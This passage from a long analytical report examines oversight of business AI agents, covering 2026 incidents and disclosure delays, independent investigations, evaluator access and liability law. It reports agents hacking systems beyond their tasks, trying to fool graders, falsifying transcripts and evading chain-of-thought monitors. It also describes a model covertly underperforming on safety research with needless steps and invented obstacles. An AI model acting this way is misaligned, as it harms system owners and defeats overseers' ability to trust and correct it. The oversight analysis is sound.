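It isn't clear why OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day but waited a month to tell Australia. The Medicare case was much less serious. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". A search of billions of runs also presumably produced many cases to check. But OpenAI could have sent Australia a short provisional warning, just as Hugging Face published what it knew without waiting to identify the attacker.

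A less charitable explanation is that Hugging Face was already investigating and would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI, while Services Australia suspected nothing. Two cases are too few to tell. Anthropic quickly told organisations that hadn't noticed anything, which counts against a general rule that providers report quickly only when they are likely to be found out. But it did so in a week when OpenAI's admission had drawn attention to this problem.

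Australia was responsible for some of the Medicare delay. OpenAI sent its email to an address where members of the public report security problems, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

Google's case is different because the company hadn't planned to tell the public. It confirmed the incident on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google said it detected the problem in July. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of July. Both could be true, but if Google learned of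 the problem from Irregular, this isn't an example of a provider finding its own failure.

Google did make sure the three companies knew, which mattered most to them. It argued that the public didn't need to know because Gemini had stopped on its own. One of Anthropic's three models also stopped once it concluded that its target was real, and Anthropic published that case anyway. The two providers evidently have different thresholds for public reporting, so a buyer who sees that one has reported fewer incidents than the other can't tell whether its models are safer or its threshold is higher.

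Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular attributes the break-ins at its tests for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single issue. Irregular says it told all four companies in late July. They disclosed the issue separately, with Google last. The public therefore learned about it in pieces over seven weeks, and for much of that time it would have looked smaller than it was.

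### Who established the facts

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could easily have explained the July attack without the other's help. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model had caused them. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but needed Hugging Face to confirm that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. A company that plans to investigate incidents with its provider's model should find out in advance whether safety filters will block such requests.

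OpenAI then brought in three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the full chain of thought, and nine of its researchers answered their questions at some length. They call the exercise an excellent precedent, and OpenAI did give them evidence that no outsider could have obtained otherwise.

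Their findings also differed from OpenAI's first account. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they hoped to fool the scoring system. A company can deal with agents that want the answers by hiding them better, but that won't help much with agents trying to deceive whoever checks their work. The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

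But OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, including the period it would cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this period as 7 to 13 July. It formally began on 26 June, but Wijk and colleagues say nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. They had agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem were out of scope.

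Those subjects were the most important ones for judging self-policing. The account of the missed alerts comes from OpenAI alone. It is probably accurate about what it covers, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself, but nobody outside the company has checked whether there were other alerts.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of their terms. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text, such as some details of how it trained the main model.

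The investigators' conclusions also depended on the evidence they received. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After it supplied a much larger set, they expanded and revised their report considerably. To see whether anything was still missing, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript that each one came from. They estimated that their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any outside investigator could use a check like this, because it doesn't rely on the provider's word that the records are complete.

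Even complete records can be wrong. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators thought the agents were only testing the technique, but they couldn't rule out falsifications that were harder to spot.

Three people also couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. This is a real example of the problem with monitoring an agent using a model from the same maker. Using a competitor's model would have reduced the problem, but OpenAI would presumably have had to let that competitor process its confidential records.

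Some people wanted outside investigators to have much more access and independence. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* accuses OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter would prefer investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. METR could expect to do some of this work itself. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September might get closer to what METR and the commenter want, depending on their terms.

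Anthropic's incidents have had less outside scrutiny. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing a review with METR, but at the end of August the review was still only planned. Meanwhile, Anthropic changed its interpretation. On 30 July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because it had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security but also two faults in the models: they had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

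Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the less flattering version. But a buyer who read only the first post would have thought better of the models than Anthropic itself did a month later. A provider's early accounts are useful because they arrive quickly, though buyers should expect them to change.

### Outsiders made mistakes too

Irregular, an outside partner, says human error on its side contributed to these incidents, so people who want independent oversight can't blame the providers alone. The name Irregular had invented for a fictional company matched a real web address, and some of its test environments had internet access by mistake. Anthropic attributes that access to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

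So one supplier's error affected tests for four of the largest AI companies. The same could happen with independent monitors. If thousands of companies bought theirs from one supplier, a single fault would expose them all at once.

The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, had an incident too. According to Anthropic, the institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. In this case, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute has no product to sell, so a commercial conflict of interest can't explain the incident, which suggests that testing capable agents safely is hard for everyone.

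The providers still share the blame for what happened at their partners. Anthropic admits that its security work had especially overlooked tests run by outsiders. It watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

Irregular also seems to have left its customers to disclose their own involvement. Such confidentiality is normal between a supplier and its customers, but a tester whose income depends on AI companies has the same reason to stay quiet as the auditors in Gujarat had. The public learned of Google's involvement only when a newspaper reported it. An evaluator with a right to publish could have described the whole problem in July.

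### What the incidents mean for an ordinary buyer

The manufacturer can't use these cases to estimate how often its invoice agent will fail, because its agent has no hacking task and runs with the usual safeguards. OpenAI says its models can become over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in its hacking test when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It also says its system for reviewing actions in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in July. Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own safeguards. These claims are plausible, but they come from the companies selling the safeguards, and METR and Redwood didn't examine them.

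The Medicare case is the most relevant to a business. That agent also lacked the usual safeguards, but it had an ordinary research task, and it broke into the portal after the site blocked its request for some information. An invoice agent that can't open a supplier's record might likewise look for another way in. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to limit the agent's login, whether or not it thinks the provider is honest.

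Much less public evidence exists about failures in agents that companies already use. METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, including some in which agents acted against their users' wishes or faked results. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that exposed users' files was in a product already on sale. But very few of the problems and near misses that companies reported to EY can have become public. Deployers also police themselves, and a company that has paid a forged invoice has little reason to announce it.

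Nobody can count the failures that nobody notices, but two separate searches make an estimate possible. In an invented example, the provider finds 20 failures of the invoice agent in a year. The manufacturer's accountants, working separately, find 10, and 5 of these are also on the provider's list. The provider found half of the failures that the accountants found, which suggests that it finds about half of all failures. That would make the total about 40:

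Estimated total = 20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40

Together, the manufacturer and the provider know of 25 failures, so about 15 have probably gone unnoticed. The number would be higher if both tend to miss the same subtle errors. This calculation requires two lists, and Anthropic's review of its test runs had only one. The manufacturer therefore benefits from doing its own checks even if the provider is honest and competent.

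The customer should also ask how the provider looks for failures, especially whether it searches its past records regularly or only after a scandal, since most of the delay in Anthropic's case came before anyone had looked. The provider should also be able to say what kind of failure it would report to a customer and how soon, and a contract can make that timing a deadline.

A deadline is of little use if the warning goes to an inbox nobody reads until the next afternoon. The manufacturer should give the provider the names of someone who can suspend the agent's login and a deputy to cover holidays.

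## How much an outside overseer can see

The providers' best argument against outside oversight is that outsiders see too little. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this, since nobody could have worked out what the agents were trying to do without OpenAI's transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum, the providers' industry body, says that internal teams know their systems deeply, and that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it.

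Whether outsiders see enough depends on what they are trying to find out. The table shows what each overseer can usually see of an invoice agent that runs on a rented model, though this varies by contract.

| | Model provider | Deployer | Independent monitor | Embedded evaluator at the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, within the limits of its contract | All if it wrote the agent, some if it bought it | For agents connected to it | Mainly from the provider's tests and internal use |
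| Tool calls | Those the model requests | Those its own systems receive, and more if the vendor shares its log | For agents connected to it | Mainly from the provider's tests and internal use |
| Results in business systems | Only what the agent's software sends back to the model | Yes | If the deployer connects them | No |
| Chain of thought | In full | Often a summary or nothing | Usually no more than the deployer gets | If the provider agrees |
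| Model internals | Yes | No | No | If the provider agrees |
| Training records | Yes | No | No | If the provider agrees |
| Other customers' incidents | Those it detects or hears about | Only published ones | Those of its own customers | If the provider agrees |

The provider can see the most, but it can't tell whether a payment was owed. Its servers receive the text of the cardboard invoice, and perhaps the order and the delivery record, but only the manufacturer can find out whether the boxes were the right grade or whether its buyer had agreed a discount over the phone. If a fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice and changes the account number, the provider may see sensible reasoning that leads to paying the fraudster. The real supplier will complain about the missing payment to the manufacturer, not to OpenAI.

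The model providers' case for overseeing agents is much stronger for explaining failures than for detecting them. An independent monitor with access to the supplier file, orders and deliveries can see most of what it needs to judge a payment, but not why the model proposed a bad one or whether the same thing happened at other companies that week.

### A log that nobody can quietly change

An outsider can trust an agent's records more if they are kept in a tamper-evident log, which relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. With a good formula, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

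Here are three records from the invoice agent. The hashes are invented, and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | What happened | Previous record's hash | This record's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent read invoice 9913 for $5,000 from supplier 2207 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent matched invoice 9913 to order 7713 | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Agent requested payment of $5,000 to supplier 2207 | b204 | 91fa |

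The logging software computes each hash from the record's contents and the previous record's hash. If an employee of the agent's vendor later changes the order number in record 2 to hide a mistake, that record's hash will no longer be b204. Record 3 still contains b204, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

A careful forger would also recompute the hashes of records 2 and 3. The chain would then look consistent, but it would no longer end in 91fa. The manufacturer can catch this if somebody outside the vendor's control, such as its own auditor, receives a copy of the latest hash every hour. The hash reveals practically nothing about the invoices, so the auditor can keep it without holding any confidential data. A forger could still change or delete records made since the last copy.

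The log proves that nobody has altered the earlier records since the auditor received the hash, but not that they were complete or true when the software wrote them. If the agent paid another invoice through a connection that doesn't write to the log, the payment will be missing even though the chain is intact. If order 7713 never existed, the chain will preserve the false record. And if an agent can edit a record before it enters the chain, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts, the hashes won't reveal the edit.

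The manufacturer can reduce these problems with ordinary bookkeeping. The accounting system, not the agent, should log each payment, and someone should compare that log with the bank statement. If a payment appears on the statement but not in the log, the log is incomplete.

### What the chain of thought is worth

A log of an agent's actions doesn't show why the agent took them. According to Business Today, Hayete Gallot of Microsoft, which sells security tools, says those tools can already observe agents' actions reliably, but judging a model's intent also requires its chain of thought. If the invoice agent tried to change supplier 2207's bank details, its reasoning might show at once that it was following hidden text in a PDF.

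Providers have a commercial reason to withhold the full text. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) notes that chains of thought, in bulk, are valuable to competitors who want to distil a model (train another model to imitate it). The manufacturer doesn't plan to do that, but a provider can't easily tell which customers do.

Even the full text is uncertain evidence, because a model can leave out the reason that mattered. If the agent writes that an account number looks wrong and then requests the payment anyway, the manufacturer has good reason to hold the money. The absence of anything suspicious in the text is much weaker evidence that the payment is fine.

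OpenAI found an example of this in GPT-6 Astra, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On some safety research tasks, Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought showed no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI then ran a coding test that presented matched tasks as either safety research or work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety version and about 16% on the capability version.

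Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, says there is no evidence that Astra did this strategically. It may have judged the tasks dubious but avoided refusing them openly. For an overseer, the motive matters less than how the problem was discovered. OpenAI's researchers first noticed it in the quality of the work, which a customer can also examine.

The problem may be growing. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's system card, as reported by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

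This weakens the providers' argument. The chain of thought is probably the most useful thing a provider can see during a payment that its customer can't. But unlike a delivery record, it seems to be getting less reliable as providers release more capable models.

### Looking before the model is finished

Some evidence about a model is easiest to find while the provider is still training it. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In Apollo's analysis, a scheming model escapes detection if it misbehaves only when it's unlikely to be caught and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier version might be less careful about when it misbehaves, or its reasoning might be easier to understand.

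In a hypothetical case, a model halfway through training writes in its chain of thought that the grader never checks phone calls, so it will claim to have phoned the supplier. The provider's staff notice this and add training examples with more honest-sounding reasoning. The finished model no longer writes such things, but it may have learned either to make the calls or just not to mention that it hasn't. An evaluator who saw only the finished model wouldn't know to investigate which it had learned.

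Apollo therefore wants outsiders to carry out what it calls training-run assessments, which could look at three kinds of evidence:

- Checkpoints, which are versions of the model that the provider saves during training. The provider could run an outsider's tests on them itself, but an outsider with direct access could follow up on odd results.
- Training data, including the tasks the model practised on and how the provider rewarded it. These could show whether the model earned rewards for deceit during its actual training and not just in a test.
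- The provider's decisions, such as what its staff noticed and how they responded. Each change may be reasonable, but many rounds of replacing ugly reasoning with nicer reasoning could teach the model to hide the problem.

Apollo also answers the complaint that outside checks delay releases. Tests of a finished model hold up its launch, but outsiders can study a training run while it continues.

Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also says that nobody has seen a scheming model emerge in the wild, so even an evaluator with perfect access wouldn't know exactly how to test for one. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it stands to gain work if they become standard. Still, keeping checkpoints and records of decisions seems worthwhile even if scheming never appears, because investigators can't recover them once the provider deletes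 them.

### What evaluators may read and publish

An evaluator sees what its agreement with the provider allows. METR has worked under several agreements that differ considerably. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had received before.

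Two of METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much the terms of a review matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge whether the report's reasoning was coherent, but they could do little to check the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing.

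Anthropic also supplied extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but under the approach to risk assessment that METR had published on 14 October, METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended much on the removed information.

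METR used this right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers can't weigh the redacted findings, but they know that the published case is incomplete.

METR and Redwood Research had less freedom in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher, who could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards,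 but the evaluators haven't verified this.

Anthropic has probably offered outside evaluators the most generous terms so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received desks, company computers and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic may redact certain information, such as customer data and some details of how it builds its models.

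### Why access is not evidence

Even with this access, evaluators have to find evidence and interpret it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title.

One difficulty is the amount of material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Suppose that one in 10,000 transcripts shows a serious fault, and that six evaluators each read 500 transcripts chosen at random. They would have about a one in four chance of seeing the fault. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 30,000 transcripts between them. Software can help them search, but then their conclusions also depend on the software.

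Test results are also hard to apply to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the settings tested. In the same article, Anka Reuel of Stanford University says results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a whole system or several agents together. Business agents are among these harder systems to test.

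Models may also notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of deception could behave well in a test and differently afterwards, and argued that outside evaluators need access to model internals to counter this. More surprisingly, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but they are less useful for predicting how often the manufacturer's agent will ignore a warning.

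An evaluation report is therefore worth more if it states what the evaluators looked for, how much they examined and what they couldn't assess. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, one of four that OpenAI agreed to in November, should meet some of this standard. A team of six will spend four months testing specific claims, for example that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't answer, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Another of the pilots, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

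### The costs of letting people in

Providers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who learns how a company trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as a clever training method. A provider can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy. For secrets short enough to remember, it has to rely on confidentiality agreements.

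*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators may also need to hide their test questions from the model provider, which could otherwise train its model to answer them. For the same reason, the manufacturer should be careful about sharing its best forged invoices with the company whose agent it is testing.

Remote access gives attackers another way in. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* that outside evaluations need to go beyond a model's inputs and outputs, but that doing this remotely requires safeguards for both the evaluator and the provider's data. OpenAI avoided some of this risk in its summer pilot by requiring evaluators to work on its premises, with an escort, on devices that never left the building. However, this limits how many evaluators can take part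 and how long they can stay.

The manufacturer faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale. A log of everything its agents do is useful to an investigator, but a thief could use it to learn whom the company pays, how much and which checks apply. The logging software should therefore remove passwords and hide most of each account number. A monitor can learn that a supplier's bank details have changed without seeing the full number.

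Storage is a minor cost for a payment agent. If each invoice produced 200 kilobytes of text and the agent handled 10,000 invoices a month, a year's records would take about 24 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Having people read them would cost far more. Delay can also matter, but most suppliers can wait a few more seconds for a monitor to approve a payment.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

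A dispute at OpenAI shows how the need for secrecy can conflict with outside oversight. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations,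 and he denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. The three researchers warned that their dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says the breach went beyond what the researchers' open letter had mentioned and denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had reported an allegation that the three shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

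OpenAI's statement didn't identify the information or explain the further breach, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to evaluators could easily overstep limits that nobody has clearly defined. CNBC (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report.

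Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. But thezvi argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

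The effect on the remaining staff may matter more than the contracts. Evaluators often need an employee to tell them which files to open, and an employee who fears dismissal may say nothing. Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and give readers some warning of gaps, but they do little for the employee. A written list of what staff may discuss with evaluators, and a promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it, would help more.

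## Who answers for an agent's mistakes, in law and in contract

Contracts largely determine what an outside overseer can see and who bears the cost when oversight fails. Suppose a fraudster sends the manufacturer a forged invoice, the invoice agent pays it, and the monitor lets the payment through. The real supplier, still unpaid, has no contract with the model provider or the monitor's vendor, so it will seek payment from the manufacturer, which will usually still owe the debt. The manufacturer can then try to recover its loss from the companies it hired.

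A company that hires someone to monitor its agent may therefore have a claim against that monitor, but the company usually still owes the same duties to outsiders.

### A chatbot and a hiring filter

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline's policy, which was on another page of the site that the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

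In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. He won C$650.88 plus interest and fees.

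A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply just as well to a larger sum. The decision also didn't depend on who had built the chatbot. California has since addressed the same point in AB 316, in force since January 2026. Under that law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that something else caused the harm.

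*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the supplier can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and been turned down by every employer. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, in a federal court in California, claiming that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability.

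Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let most of it continue. American discrimination law covers an employer's legal agents, meaning people or companies that act on its behalf, and Mobley had plausibly claimed that employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants. She distinguished this from a spreadsheet that only sorts applicants by an employer's own criteria. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, which Workday denies.

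*Mobley* rests on the wording of discrimination law, so it offers little guidance on who bears the loss from a forged invoice. But it suggests that a supplier takes on more legal risk when its product makes a decision than when it only informs one. When a company delegates a decision in this way, both the company and the supplier can be sued.

### The EU's division of duties

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider and the deployer of a "high-risk" AI system. The Act uses "provider" for the company that supplies the system under its own name, which may not be the company that trained the model. If the manufacturer buys a hiring agent from a software vendor, and the agent runs on an OpenAI model, the vendor is the provider and the manufacturer is the deployer. OpenAI has other duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, such as giving the vendor technical information about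 it.

| | Provider of the high-risk system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Builds the system to log events automatically, and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns trained people with the authority to do so |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses evidence of how the system performs throughout its life | Watches the system in use, and suspends it and warns the provider if it seems dangerous |
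| Serious incidents | Reports to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of one | Tells the provider immediately, then the authorities |

These duties depend on each other. The manufacturer's recruiters can't overrule the hiring agent if the vendor gave them no way to, and even a well-designed override won't help if they have no time to look at applications. The rule on records has a gap, because each company must keep only the logs it controls. If the vendor holds all of them, the manufacturer needs a contract to see them.

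A deployer also becomes a provider if it builds a high-risk system for its own use, puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a general system for a high-risk use. A manager who sets up an ordinary AI office assistant to rank job applicants could therefore make the company subject to a provider's heavier duties.

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system before selling it, without outside approval. Unlike the White House Accord, the EU backs this self-assessment with public inspectors and fines. For a large company, fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

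None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, because the list covers uses such as hiring and judging people's creditworthiness, not paying a company's suppliers. The EU's new product liability rules won't help the manufacturer much either. They cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals rather than companies. For a wrong payment, the manufacturer will mostly have to rely on its contracts.

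### What financial supervisors expect

Banks have used models bought from other companies for decades, so the rules for banks are a good guide to what careful oversight might involve elsewhere. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, published *AI in financial services* on 19 October 2026. It gives examples of good and poor practice that the regulator has seen in firms' use of AI.

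The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) doesn't add any rules, but it says existing rules already make firms accountable for AI services they outsource. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA found that some firms had accepted vendors' assurances without testing them. One firm had built a product around a single model and had to redesign it when the provider retired the model. Another had designed its service to work with more than one provider.

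Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the FCA wants compliance, risk and audit staff to have the expertise to challenge AI systems and the authority to intervene. It also warns firms not to rely too much on people to catch an agent's mistakes. If staff keep having to step in, firms should consider changing the agent or how they use it.

In a speech the same day, an FCA official said that firms' incident reports must include significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). These reports would give the regulator evidence it can't get from providers' own disclosures. The FCA also plans to work with AI companies and others on a framework for financial agents that covers their identity, delegated authority and who is accountable for them.

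The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), takes the FCA's message to be that firms can't outsource responsibility to vendors or models. But in April the FCA reported, after working with around 140 firms, that they found it hard to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). The regulator is therefore holding firms accountable for something it knows they struggle to check. This may be the right policy, because a firm can refuse to buy what it can't assess, but it works only if enough firms do so.

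American regulators have written more about independence. In April 2026 three of them, including the Federal Reserve, replaced their 2011 guidance on the models banks use for tasks such as estimating losses. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* asks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with technical knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on what they find.

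An independent monitor would meet only the second of these conditions. The guidance also says that the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. The 2011 version put more weight on separation and said that people with no stake in the result should generally do the checking. The new wording gives banks more freedom but makes it easier for them to call a friendly internal review rigorous.

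When a bank buys a model from a vendor, the guidance recommends that the bank or an outside party validate it, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. They can do this partly by comparing the model's outputs with what later happened. The manufacturer could similarly check the agent's payments against complaints from suppliers.

However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The bulletin also says that the guidance isn't enforceable and will be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A bank therefore can't point to the guidance as a complete set of rules for a payment agent.

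The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) The OCC tells examiners that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible harm increases, even if the technology is simple. A basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

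Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says examiners may look at whether someone can reverse an agent's actions, how much it does alone and how broad its permissions are. A payment agent is high-risk on all three measures. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough if later changes to its model or prompts, or changes made by a supplier, alter its behaviour.

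The framework creates no new duties, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. These law firms advise banks on AI, so they gain if banks take the framework seriously. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists proposed guidance on managing suppliers, dated 11 September, so the rules may change soon.

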